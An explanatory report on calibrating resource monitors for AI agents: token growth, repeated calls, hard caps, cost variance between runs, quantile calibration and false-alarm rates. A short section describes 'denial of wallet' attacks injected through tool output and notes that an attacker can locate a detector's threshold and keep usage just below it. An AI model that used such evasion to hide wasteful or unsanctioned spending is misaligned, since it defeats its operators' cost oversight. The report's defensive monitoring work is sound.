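# Setting alarm thresholds for AI agents' resource use: false alarms and undetected waste

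## What a resource monitor measures and what a threshold decides

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools. It searches files, runs commands or fetches web pages, reads the results, and repeats this until it returns an answer. Each use of the model costs money because providers charge by the token (a word or a piece of one), and nobody fixes in advance how many uses a task will take. An agent that gets stuck can keep spending for hours without producing anything useful. A resource monitor is software that measures an agent's resource use as it works and acts when a measurement rises above a set value, called the threshold. This value is difficult to choose because a threshold that is too low stops agents that are working properly, while one that is too high lets waste continue.

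### The agent loop and its bill

Agents share a basic cycle, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The host, the software that runs the agent, builds a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model may first generate reasoning tokens, which are intermediate text that providers bill as output. It then returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the host carries it out, appends the returned text to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt to the model again. A step is one model call and the tool calls it triggers. A run is everything from the first model call on a task to the last. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control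 to the user.

The bill grows faster than the number of steps because the host resends the history. A tool result that arrives at step 2 is still in the prompt at step 3, at step 4 and at every later step, and the provider charges for processing it each time. Some hosts let the provider store the conversation, but earlier tool results can count as billable input there too, as Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, point out. Let P be the length of the starting prompt and T the average length of a tool return. The first call processes P tokens, the next P + T, the one after that P + 2T, and call number N processes P + (N−1)·T. Adding these up gives the cumulative input over N calls:

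N·P + N(N−1)/2·T

With P = 3,000 and T = 1,000, a run of 20 calls processes 250,000 input tokens and a run of 40 calls processes 900,000. The longer run uses 3.6 times as many tokens for twice as many calls, even though nothing has gone wrong.

Actual bills usually climb less steeply. Providers can reuse the computation for the unchanged part of a prompt (prompt caching), and Bolin reports that with cache hits the computation needed to run the model grows linearly. The bill still grows faster than that, because reused input is discounted, not free. Khan (2026) reports in *Token Budgets* that Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal rate for it. If every resent token in the example got that discount, 20 calls would cost as much as 44,800 fresh tokens and 40 calls as much as 127,800, or 2.9 times as much. Caching can also fail. When the list of tools changes mid-conversation, the provider has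 to process the prompt afresh, so the cost of a step can jump although the agent is doing nothing unusual. Codex also compacts long conversations by replacing the history with a shorter version once it passes a set length, so the prompt in a normal run can grow, shrink and grow again.

### Signals and responses

Monitors mostly watch for token growth, repeated tool calls and stalled progress. Token growth is the increase in prompt length from one call to the next. In the example it stays at 1,000 tokens however long the run gets, so a jump of 20,000 stands out immediately, while the cumulative total would take longer to look unusual. Repeated calls are easy to count, at least when the agent uses the same tool with exactly the same arguments. Stalled progress is the hardest to measure because the host needs some evidence of progress, such as a test that failed before and now passes.

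Some of these signals detect waste that others miss. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes overthinking from unbounded drift. In overthinking, the model stays on the task and stops normally but produces far more than is useful. In unbounded drift, generation falls into loops and no longer ends reliably. A loop of tool calls produces repeats that a monitor can detect, but overthinking may produce none, and its token count looks much like that of a hard problem.

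The readings can be wrong. Khan cites four reports of missing or incorrect provider usage figures in Pydantic AI, a framework for building agents. Khan also simulated a provider that reported only half the usage it charged for. Of 1,000 simulated sessions, 666 exceeded a spending limit that none exceeded when the figures were accurate, and the host's own ledger did not show the overruns.

Once a value passes the threshold, the monitor can log the event, warn someone, slow the agent, pause it until a person decides, or stop it. A threshold that is sensible for logging may be reckless for stopping the agent. *SPOQ* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating several coding agents, recommends a warning at 80% of the budget, throttling at 90% and a halt at 100%. It also suggests a budget of 50,000 input tokens for a standard task. If that budget counts every resent token, the example run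 reaches 42,000 at its seventh call, which triggers the warning, and 52,000 at its eighth, which triggers the halt before any throttling has occurred. Late in a run, one call can use more tokens than the gap between two stages, so the stages need wider spacing than it first appears.

### False alarms, misses, delay and leakage

An agent with the same P and T is researching a question. Its first six steps go well, but at step 7 the search service breaks. Every search now returns the same error page, and the agent keeps sending the same query. If nothing stops it, it gives up at step 18. Another agent is working properly, but it is waiting for a software build and has to ask for the status five times in a row before the build is ready. The monitor stops any run that makes the same call a certain number of times in a row, and the person who sets the monitor has to choose that number.

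| Identical calls that trigger a stop | Broken-search run | Detection delay | Leakage | Build-waiting run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Stops at step 8 | 1 step | 52,000 tokens | False alarm |
| 4 | Stops at step 10 | 3 steps | 75,000 tokens | False alarm |
| 6 | Stops at step 12 | 5 steps | 102,000 tokens | Finishes |
| 15 | Miss: runs on to step 18, using 207,000 tokens | None | None | Finishes |

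A false alarm is an alarm or a stop on a run that was using resources legitimately. A miss is a wasteful run on which the monitor never acts. Detection delay is the number of steps between the start of the waste and the alarm, and it is defined only for runs that trigger an alarm.

Leakage is what the run has consumed up to and including the step at which the monitor acts. Zhang and colleagues count it this way in their experiments. The total includes the triggering step because the provider has already billed for it by the time the host can refuse the next one. If a run becomes wasteful partway through, leakage overstates the waste because it also counts the earlier, useful steps. Of the 75,000 tokens in the table, 33,000 went on six good steps. The overstatement is small in an experiment where the waste starts almost at once.

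A threshold of six looks right here only because it has to classify just two runs correctly. Among several hundred legitimate runs, a few will repeat a call eight or ten times for good reasons, and some faulty runs will repeat it fewer times. How far the two groups overlap depends on the benign variance, the spread in resource use among legitimate runs.

### Detectors and hard caps

The repeated-call rule is an anomaly detector, which acts on a pattern that is rare in healthy runs. A hard cap is a fixed limit on tokens, calls or money that stops a run whether or not anything about it looks unusual. Because a cap doesn't depend on recognizing waste, it also limits kinds of waste that nobody anticipated, but it does nothing below the limit. A cap of 900,000 tokens would let the whole broken-search run through, and would stop a healthy run with the same P and T at its forty-first call.

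Zhang and colleagues combine a growth detector with hard limits on prompt size, tool calls and spending. The limits are meant to catch waste that grows too slowly to trigger the detector. When they replayed recorded attacks, a growth rule acted after 2.33 steps on average, while a fixed ceiling of 20,000 tokens acted after 4.67 and allowed about five times as much leakage. Neither rule stopped any of 1,050 legitimate test runs, but the growth rule achieved this only after the researchers adjusted it in response to two false alarms.

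Caps can leak too, and how much depends on when the host checks them. Khan ran an agent caught in a retry loop under a limit of two cents. Five common arrangements went over the limit in 30 runs out of 30. Two of them tracked spending but checked it after each call, which lets one call too many through. The other three relied on limits to the number of steps or turns, which say little about money; in a companion test with other models, step limits of this sort overshot by up to 1,395% of the cap. A version that reserved a worst-case estimate before each call, and refused any call that did not fit, stayed within the limit every time. (With the model's randomness switched off, the thirty repeats were nearly identical, so this is closer to one demonstration than to thirty.)

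Checking beforehand also has a drawback, because the estimate has to err on the high side. Khan's default method reserves four to six times what a call turns out to cost. In a small trial with a five-cent limit, it refused 18 of 40 tasks with about a fifth of the money unspent. It also works poorly for models that generate hidden reasoning tokens. There can be 5 to 50 times as many of these as visible output tokens, and the host cannot know the number before the call, so Khan recommends relying first on the provider's limits on reasoning.

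### Waste by accident and by attack

Most of what is known about accidental waste comes from individual reports. In a case study in *SPOQ*, one runaway agent used about $15 in tokens before anyone noticed. The largest collection of reports is Khan's catalogue of June 2026. Khan searched the public issue reports of 21 open-source agent projects for phrases such as "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. Of those, 63 are confirmed overruns that a user reported. The rest are gaps that maintainers acknowledged, requests for budget controls, and a few borderline cases.

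Retry loops form the biggest group, with 27 of the 110 entries. Another 22 concern costs that users could not see properly, which is also a problem for monitors because they depend on the same figures. The rest involve growing prompts (13), growing storage (13), frameworks with no usable budget control (12), agents that hand work to several others at once (11), settings that the software silently ignored (6) and oversized images (6). These counts are rough. When a second person sorted the entries independently, the two agreed only moderately on the kind of failure (a kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but they agreed well on whether an entry was a confirmed bug or something else.

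The losses vary widely. One user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending, the largest loss in the catalogue. Another spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because of a loop in compaction, the step meant to keep long conversations affordable. Monitors that use a language model also add their own cost. In Mastra, a framework for building agents, a component that observed the agent's work processed up to 2 million tokens in a single call.

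Khan selected cases because they overran, so the catalogue shows that overruns recur but, as Khan says, not how common they are. To check whether the search terms had produced the pattern, Khan also drew 20 popular agent projects without any cost-related filter and found qualifying reports in 12 of them, with a single reader doing the classification. This makes it less likely that the problem is peculiar to the original 21 projects. But the check only counts projects with at least one complaint, and nobody knows how many uneventful runs there were for each complaint. The selection also explains why Khan found no overrun that someone had prevented before a user paid for it, since people rarely file bug reports about losses they avoided.

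Waste can also be deliberate. Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021), in *Denial of Wallet*, described an attack on serverless computing, a form of cloud hosting in which customers pay each time their code runs. The attacker aims for "forced financial exhaustion". The victim's service may keep running, but the victim pays for computation that serves no purpose. Zhang and colleagues apply the term "denial of wallet" to agents, where material from a malicious tool stays in the history and the provider charges the victim for it again at every step. Their most expensive attack run cost $3.40 at list prices, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive legitimate run. OWASP, a community project on software security, includes the wider risk as "unbounded consumption" in its 2026 list of ten security risks for language-model applications, where it ranks sixth, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top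 10*.

An attack and a fault can look the same on a usage graph, and a hard cap limits the loss from either. The difference matters more for a detector, because an attacker, unlike a broken search service, can watch whether the agent carries on, work out roughly where the threshold lies, and keep usage below it.

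## How much ordinary agent runs differ in cost

Legitimate runs differ in cost because some tasks take more work than others and because an agent rarely takes the same steps when it repeats a task. A monitor with no information about the task has to allow for both kinds of variation, but if it has records of what the same task cost before, it only has to allow for the variation between repeated runs, which is usually much smaller. Most measurements of either kind come from coding agents, because coding benchmarks supply hundreds of tasks with tests that show whether the agent succeeded.

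### Differences between tasks

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight language models on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues from GitHub. Each model attempted each problem four times with the same host software, for a total of about 16,000 runs. Averaged over models and repeats, the problem that used the most tokens used about seven million more than the problem that used the fewest.

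It is hard to predict which problems will use the most tokens. The benchmark's expert estimates of how long each problem would take a professional developer match token use only loosely (a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order). Of the problems that experts put at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem they put at over an hour. The models' own estimates were not much better. Bai and colleagues asked the models to inspect the code and estimate their token use before starting work. The correlation with actual use never exceeded 0.39, and every model underestimated its use.

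A single earlier run of the same task predicts its cost far better than runs of other tasks do. Smékal (2026, *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*) ran a newer model, Kimi K3, on five problems from the same benchmark. The median cost ranged from 11 cents on one problem to $1.16 on another. When Smékal predicted each problem's cost from the other four, the typical error was 161%. One trial run on the problem being predicted, at a cost of 11 cents, reduced the error to 36%.

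### Differences between repeated runs

Bai and colleagues also compared the costs of each model's four runs on the same problem. On average, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and the spread between runs was largest on the most expensive problems.

Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) found slightly wider gaps in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, a study of whether clean code makes agents cheaper to run. Both work at SonarSource, which makes software for checking code quality. They built six pairs of code repositories that behave the same but differ in cleanliness, and wrote 33 tasks for them. Claude Code attempted each task ten times on each version, for a total of 660 trials. Cleaner code reduced input tokens by 7.1% and left the success rate almost unchanged.

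Within a group of ten trials of the same task with the same code, the highest input token count was typically 2.5 times the lowest, and the ratio was above two in about 72% of groups. In one group, the trials ranged from 1.4 million to 10.6 million input tokens. Trivedi and Schmitt warn that a difference of around 10% on a single task may be noise, and a small amount of waste is similarly hard to distinguish from noise when monitoring an agent.

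Smékal tested whether a better task description makes costs more predictable. The 2,700 runs covered five problems, twelve descriptions of each and three reasoning settings, with 15 repeats of every combination. The full specification had eight parts, including requirements, edge cases and worked scenarios. Cutting it to a plain prose description of what the user needs raised spending by 29.7% on average (90% interval 5.1% to 58.7%), and the effect varied from 13% on one problem to 115% on another.

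The description did not measurably change the spread in cost between repeats. Smékal reports this spread as a factor of 1.34 (the geometric standard deviation), and it stayed between 1.29 and 1.40 for every description. If a run typically costs $1, a factor of 1.34 means that about two thirds of repeats should cost between 75 cents and $1.34. So although fuller descriptions can lower the bill, they don't justify setting the threshold at a smaller multiple of the average.

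The figures 2, 2.5 and 1.34 are more consistent than they look, because the gap between the cheapest and most expensive runs tends to grow as a task is repeated. If the logarithms of costs follow a bell curve, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of 1.34, the most expensive of four runs should cost about 1.9 times as much as the cheapest, and the most expensive of ten about 2.5 times. The three studies imply about the same typical spread despite using different models and host software, which is reassuring. But individual tasks can be much less predictable, as the group that reached 10.6 million tokens shows.

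Very long runs may be more predictable. *AlphaLab* (2026) describes a system of agents that runs research campaigns of around 50 experiments. Five repeats with GPT-5.2 used between 74 and 97 million input tokens each. The highest total was only 1.3 times the lowest, whereas a factor of 1.34 would predict a ratio of about 2. Differences in token use between experiments may average out within a campaign, although five repeats are too few to be sure.

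### Whether expensive runs are better runs

Only part of this spread is legitimate. Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs on each problem by cost and compared success rates at each rank. The success rate rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. When they counted only output tokens, it fell at the highest costs. Agents also repeatedly viewed and edited the same files much more often in the expensive runs.

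Some of the measured benign variance is therefore probably waste. Nobody sorted the 16,000 runs into legitimate and wasteful ones, and a company that builds a baseline from its own logs usually won't have sorted its runs either. If it bases a threshold on that baseline, its agents' habitual waste will count as normal.

If success levels off as cost rises, the most expensive runs still solve their problems about as often as the second cheapest, so a monitor that stopped them would lose those solutions. The extra tokens raised the success rate little on average, but the host can't know during a run whether the agent would have succeeded with fewer.

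### Where the thirty-fold figure comes from

Smékal also writes that two identical runs can differ by a factor of 30, which seems hard to reconcile with a typical ratio of two. The figure comes from Bai and colleagues, who write in their abstract and introduction that runs on the same task can differ by "up to" 30 times. None of their detailed results show which problem or which runs produced that difference. They repeat both figures on their project page, *How Do Coding Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), without explaining the larger one.

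The original paper also doesn't state that the two runs used the same model. Smékal later describes them as identical repeats, and *ACEM* (2026), which presents a method for estimating the cost of agent-written software, attributes the gap to repeated executions "by the same model". That may be right, but the original paper doesn't establish it.

The average ratio can be two even if the maximum is 30, because eight models and 500 problems make 4,000 groups of four runs, and only one group has to reach 30. The maximum is even less surprising if it compares runs by different models, because Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same problems.

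Ordinary variation of the size Smékal measured would not produce a thirty-fold gap. With a factor of 1.34, and if the logarithms of cost follow a bell curve, the largest gap within any of 4,000 groups of four runs would be around five- or sixfold. Something else must have contributed, such as an unusually erratic task, a run that ended almost at once, or a change of model. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a study of 11,712 agent runs, also puts the possible variation on a single task at more than tenfold, so extreme gaps are credible. But they are a poor guide to most runs, and a threshold set at 30 times the usual cost to avoid false alarms would miss almost all waste.

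### Long tails and misleading averages

A run can't cost less than zero, but it can cost many times the usual amount. Costs therefore cluster at the low end, with a long right tail of expensive runs. This skew undermines the popular rule of setting the threshold at the mean of past runs plus three standard deviations, because the expectation that only about 1 run in 740 will exceed that threshold assumes that costs follow a symmetrical bell curve.

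Suppose nine legitimate runs used 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 110, 130, 160 and 250 thousand tokens, and a tenth, also legitimate, used a million.

| Rule | Threshold from the first nine runs | Threshold from all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Mean plus three standard deviations | 300,000 tokens | 1,060,000 tokens |
| The same rule applied to logarithms | 450,000 tokens | 1,720,000 tokens |
| Three times the median | 270,000 tokens | 300,000 tokens |

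A single long run raises the first threshold by a factor of about 3.5. If that run happened before the monitor's owner calculated the threshold, a faulty run could use 900,000 tokens, nine times the median, without setting off an alarm. If the long run happened afterwards, the monitor would stop it. The standard deviation is so sensitive to one long run because it squares each run's distance from the mean, and the longest run accounts for 86% of the sum of those squares.

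The median is the middle value, so one extreme run hardly changes it. A threshold at a multiple of the median is therefore stable too, but someone has to choose the multiple, and three times the median would have stopped the legitimate run of a million tokens. Using a quantile makes that choice more explicit. The 99% quantile is the value that 99% of legitimate runs stay below, so a threshold there should give false alarms on about 1% of them, whatever the shape of the distribution. However, estimating a high quantile takes many runs.

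Taking logarithms addresses the shape of the distribution by turning equal ratios into equal distances, so a run at half the typical cost and a run at double lie equally far from the middle. Smékal's results support this treatment, since the spread in dollars rose almost in proportion to the average cost. If runs vary by a factor of 1.34 and their logarithms again follow a bell curve, the mean plus three standard deviations is about twice the median. About 1 legitimate run in 100 exceeds that threshold, seven times the 1 in 740 expected under the rule. Applying the rule to the logarithms raises the threshold to 2.4 times the median and restores the expected rate. However, logarithms don't protect a small sample from one extreme run, and in the table they make both thresholds higher.

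Someone setting an alarm threshold needs to keep extreme runs in the data, because legitimate runs at the expensive end cause false alarms. Trivedi and Schmitt dropped every trial more than 50% away from its group's median, which removed 9.7% of trials. That was reasonable because they wanted to compare averages. A spread like Smékal's would put about 8% of runs above this filter's upper limit and 1% below its lower one, so most of the trials they dropped were probably expensive.

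### Which runs to compare with

Every threshold depends on a reference class, the set of past runs with which the monitor compares a new one. If the class is too broad, the monitor can miss waste in some runs and raise false alarms on others. Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 used an average of 50,600 tokens per run on a benchmark of knowledge questions and 771,200 on one that tests understanding of long documents. If a host handled equal numbers of each and set one threshold at three times the overall average, a knowledge question could use 24 times its normal amount before triggering an alarm, while a long-document question would trigger one at 1.6 times its normal amount.

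Smékal's experiment initially limited every run to 60 turns, which seemed generous for well-specified tasks but caused false alarms on the others. Most of the 112 runs it stopped had short task descriptions, because those agents needed more turns to finish. Smékal repeated all 112 with a limit of 120, and 108 completed successfully.

The reasoning setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, affects cost about as much as task type does. On Smékal's five problems, the highest setting cost between 3.6 and 6.5 times as much as the lowest. The host's records may not show which setting applied. According to *The Price of Thinking* (2026), a request to Claude Sonnet 5 that omits the setting gets high effort by default. If a provider changed such a default, costs would shift even if the host's own configuration stayed the same.

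Each model needs its own baseline too, and tokens and money may need separate ones. In *AlphaLab*, a campaign with GPT-5.2 used 84 million tokens and cost about $150. The same kind of campaign with Claude Opus 4.6 used 117 million tokens and cost about $200. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it used the most tokens, 195 million, but cost the least, about $120.

Each division narrows the spread but leaves fewer runs to learn from. A host with five task types, four models and three reasoning settings has 60 classes. Records of 3,000 runs would give it an average of 50 per class, and rare combinations may have only two or three. Sharing some information between classes can help. Smékal assumed that the relative costs of different settings were the same on every problem, learned them from four problems, and used a single run to set the overall level for the fifth. With only that one run of the new task,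 the budget had to be 1.9 times the prediction to cover the actual cost in 90% of settings.

A baseline goes out of date when the agent switches to a new model version, and multiplying the old figures by a constant may not correct it. Bai and colleagues compared problems that every model solved with problems that every model failed. GPT-5 used less than half a million more tokens on the failed problems, while Kimi-K2 used about two million more, so the difference in token use between the two models depends on whether they solve the problem.

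Old runs still have some value. Ouyang and colleagues trained a forecasting system on some models and tested it on an unseen one. Its forecasts of the cost of the next model call were slightly worse than simply guessing the new model's median. After 20 tasks with the new model, the forecasts were 5% better than that guess. With only 3 to 10 tasks available, combining them with the old data worked better than using them alone. The experiment compared different models, not successive versions of one, and a minor update may have a smaller effect on costs. Until there are enough new runs, whoever sets the monitor has to choose between a threshold that may no longer fit and one based on very few runs.

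## False-alarm rates and how thresholds are calibrated

The number of past runs needed to set a threshold depends mainly on the false-alarm rate the monitor's owner will accept. This rate is the share of legitimate runs on which the monitor acts. People often pick a threshold that looks sensible without choosing a rate, and *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) points out that the resulting rate usually becomes clear only after deployment. To calibrate a threshold, the owner first chooses a tolerable rate, written α, and then uses records of legitimate runs to find a threshold that should produce it.

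### From past runs to a threshold

The usual procedure is to take a high quantile of resource use among legitimate runs, add a margin, and test the result on legitimate runs that played no part in setting it. To find the quantile, sort the n recorded runs from cheapest to most expensive and set the threshold at the run with the rank

⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 runs and α = 1%, the rank is 198. The threshold is then the second-highest value on record, and the monitor acts on anything above it.

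The formula uses n+1 because it counts the new run as well as the n old ones. The 199 old runs leave 200 places where a new one could fall: below the lowest, between two neighbours, or above the highest. If the new run is like the old ones (statisticians call this exchangeability), each place is equally likely. Two of the 200 lie above the threshold, so the false-alarm rate is 1%. The assumption fails if the host has since switched models or taken on a new kind of task.

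The formula also implies a minimum number of runs. The rank can't be higher than n, so n has to be at least 1/α − 1. A target of 5% needs 19 runs, 1% needs 99, and 0.1% needs 999. At these minimums, the threshold equals the highest resource use recorded in any legitimate run.

Even then, the rate is right only on average. If many hosts each recorded 99 runs, some would happen to include a run with very high token use and get fewer false alarms than intended, while others would get more. The chance that a given host's true rate exceeds 1% is 0.99 to the power of 99, or 37%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) sets a stricter standard for monitors that read a language model's internal activations for signs of unsafe behavior. The chance of exceeding the target rate α must itself be small, say 5%. Meeting that standard requires at least ln(0.05)/ln(1−α) independent legitimate cases,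 and the same formula applies to token use.

| Target false-alarm rate | Runs needed to meet it on average | Runs needed to meet it with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

More runs can't correct for a difference between the calibration data and live use. In one of Gao's experiments, thresholds meant to keep the false-alarm rate at or below 10% gave false alarms on 18.7% and 20.0% of the test cases. In another, Gao declined to set a threshold because there were only 23 independent cases, too few to support even a 10% target at this confidence level.

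A margin is meant to absorb some of that difference, but the calibration runs can't show how large the margin should be. The held-back runs can test the threshold, as long as nobody changes it after seeing the result. If someone raises it to remove two false alarms, those runs become calibration data, and the new threshold needs to be tested on new runs. Near-copies of the same task also need to stay on one side of the split, because otherwise the test runs will resemble the calibration runs more closely than future runs will.

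### Calibration by task in *Bounded Autonomy*

In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of calibration to token budgets. Their host divides each task into subtasks and gives each subtask a fixed budget when that subtask starts. They calibrate the budget separately for each model and each of five domains in a benchmark of tool-using agents, such as airline and telecom customer service.

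The procedure uses one observation per task, however many subtasks the task contains. For each subtask, the researchers calculate how much credit the host would have needed to let it finish, including the worst-case amount that the host reserves before each model call. They then proceed as follows:

1. Record the largest subtask requirement in each task, and take the 95% quantile of these values as a baseline.
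2. Divide the tasks into five groups. For each group, calculate the baseline from the other four, and score each task by how far its largest requirement lies above or below that baseline. These are out-of-fold scores, because no task helps to set the baseline that it is compared with.
3. Sort the scores and take the one with rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as a correction, with α set to 5%.
4. Recalculate the baseline from all the tasks, add the correction, and increase the result by 2%.

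If the final baseline is 100,000 tokens and the correction is 15,000, the budget is 117,300. (If the first request alone would need more than the calibrated amount, the host starts from that request instead.)

Counting tasks is sensible because subtasks and repeated runs of the same task tend to be similar. Running each of 23 tasks ten times would give 230 runs but little information about what a twenty-fourth task might need. Repeats are useful to a host that runs the same job every night, because it needs to predict future runs of that job.

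Some domains have few tasks for a 5% target. If the agent didn't complete a task, its token use shows only the minimum it would have needed, so Chen and colleagues give the task an infinite score. Calibration fails if the selected score is infinite. Applying their formula to their task counts gives the following.

| Domain | Training tasks | Rank of the score used | Infinite scores allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
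| Telecom | 210 | 201 | 9 |
| Retail | 60 | 58 | 2 |
| Banking | 58 | 57 | 1 |
| Airline | 23 | 23 | 0 |
| Mock (a small practice domain) | 3 | 4, so unavailable | None |

Chen and colleagues report results for all five domains, including the one where their formula can't produce a budget, but they don't explain how they set the budget there. The banking budget raises a similar question. Without the budget system, agents failed 55% of the banking test tasks. At a similar rate, they would fail about 32 of the 58 training tasks, but the formula allows only one failure. The researchers may have used only completed runs or repeated the failed ones, but they don't say. The choice affects the budget because some models use far more tokens on problems they fail, and a failed run isn't necessarily wasteful.

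Chen and colleagues state that their procedure has no finite-sample guarantee, so the false-alarm rate may not stay below 5% for a given number of tasks. This is because the scores measure distances from baselines calculated on about four fifths of the tasks, but the last step adds the correction to a baseline calculated on all of them. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, analyze a closely related method that leaves out one observation at a time. That method usually comes close to its target, but they construct cases in which its predicted range never contains the new value.

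Two alternatives do guarantee a limit on the false-alarm rate. The simpler one calculates the baseline from some tasks and the correction from others, which keeps the target rate but leaves fewer tasks for each purpose. The other, which Barber and colleagues call CV+, keeps the separate baselines instead of replacing them with a new one. Its guarantee is weaker, with a worst-case rate of a little over 10% for a 5% target.

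An even simpler fix for this budget is to use the task requirement at the chosen rank directly, which would take one line of code and restore the guarantee for tasks like those in the training set. The baseline is a single number for the whole domain, so subtracting it in step 2 and adding it back in step 4 almost cancel out, leaving roughly that requirement. The longer procedure would be worth the added complexity if the baseline varied with the task, for instance with the length of the user's request.

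Chen and colleagues don't report how many legitimate tasks went over budget, so it's unclear how close the budgets came to their 5% target. Overall success on ordinary tasks was about the same with and without the system, but false alarms wouldn't necessarily have lowered it, because an interrupted task could draw on a reserve and still succeed.

### What a clean test can prove

The true false-alarm rate can be substantial even when a test produces no false alarms. Zhang and colleagues ran their growth rule on 210 legitimate scenarios without an alarm and reported an upper bound of 1.4% on the rate. They used the rule of three, by which the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n after n independent runs without an alarm. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no alarms is (1−p)^n. That chance is about 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3,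 and it is smaller for any higher rate.

For a company whose agents complete 10,000 runs a day, a rate of 1.4% would mean 140 false alarms daily, and the test couldn't rule out a rate that high. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a false alarm.

Those runs also have to be independent. The two false alarms that led Zhang and colleagues to adjust their rule occurred when they repeated the 210 scenarios with other models and providers. The rate over all 1,050 runs was 0.19%. The repeats show how the rule performs with different models, but they add no new tasks. If the company's own tasks include something missing from the 210 scenarios, such as a tool that returns very long documents, running the scenarios five times won't show whether it causes false alarms.

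### Rates per check, per run and per day

A monitor may compare a run with its threshold after every step, so a legitimate run has many chances to trigger a false alarm. Suppose each check has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run of 50 checks is

1 − 0.999^50 = 4.9%

A false-alarm rate that seems negligible for one check therefore affects about one run in 20. In Gao's more severe example, a 5% rate per check becomes 40% over 10 checks and 64% over 20.

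Checks on the same run are rarely independent. A cumulative token count never falls, so a run that is over a fixed limit at one check stays over it at every later one. When alarms cluster like this, fewer runs are affected. With 50 checks and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check, the rate per run must be between 0.1%, if the same runs trigger an alarm at every check, and 50 × 0.1% = 5%, if no run triggers more than one. Assuming independence gives a rate very close to 5% here, so multiplying the rate per check by the number of checks is a simple and cautious estimate.

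The length of the test runs matters for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues' legitimate runs averaged only about three steps. The two false alarms involved three of the 2,292 steps that the growth rule checked, or 0.13%. At the same rate per step, about 6% of runs with 50 independent checks would trigger a false alarm, compared with the 0.19% measured per run.

The owner can avoid this conversion by calibrating on whole runs. The owner takes each legitimate run's highest reading, such as its largest jump in prompt length, and applies the rank formula to those maximums. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses this method for models that control robots. The method keeps the false-alarm rate per run at or below α, on average over calibration samples, however strongly the checks are correlated. New runs still have to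 resemble the old ones, including in length, because a longer run has more chances to produce a high reading.

A single threshold for the whole run can also fit poorly when readings normally rise as the agent works. A prompt of 60,000 tokens may be normal at step 50 but alarming at step 3. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), another study of robot control, therefore uses a threshold that changes over time. Its shape comes from the average path of successful runs, and its height is set so that a new successful run should stay below it throughout with probability 1−α. According to the study, this guarantee holds only approximately for tasks absent from the calibration data.

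Using several monitors also raises the false-alarm rate. If separate rules for token growth, repeated calls and stalled progress each have a false-alarm rate of 1% per run, together they can cause false alarms in up to 3% of runs. An owner who wants 1% overall can set each rule's rate to a third of that, but each rule would then need about 300 calibration runs instead of 99.

A false-alarm rate is easier to judge as alarms per hour or per day. For a detector that checks its data every ten seconds, *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) converts a rate of 0.1% per check into roughly one false alarm every three hours. For agents, the number of false alarms per day is the rate per run multiplied by the number of legitimate runs per day.

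### The base-rate problem

Most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day, of which 5 are wasteful. The monitor detects 80% of wasteful runs and has a false-alarm rate of 0.2% per run. It catches 4 of the 5 wasteful runs but also flags about 20 of the 9,995 legitimate ones, so only 4 of about 24 alarms are real.

People tend to expect a much higher share because they focus on the detector's accuracy and overlook how rare waste is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. The table shows how the share changes with the false-alarm rate when the monitor still catches four wasteful runs a day. The last column applies the rule of three.

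| False-alarm rate per run | False alarms a day | Real alarms | Clean test runs needed to support the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 4 of 104 (4%) | 300 |
| 0.2% | 20 | 4 of 24 (17%) | 1,500 |
| 0.05% | 5 | 4 of 9 (44%) | 6,000 |
| 0.02% | 2 | 4 of 6 (67%) | 15,000 |

Improving detection helps much less than lowering the false-alarm rate. If the monitor caught all five wasteful runs at a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, the share of alarms that are real would rise only from 17% to 20%. The table is somewhat optimistic because raising the threshold to reduce false alarms would usually miss more waste too.

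Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects break-ins to computer systems. Axelsson imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. If a detector recognized every intrusive record and falsely flagged only 1 in 100,000 harmless ones, 66% of its alarms would be real. If it recognized only 70% of intrusive records, 58% of its alarms would be real. With perfect detection but a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than the ability to recognize intrusions, limited how useful such systems could be.

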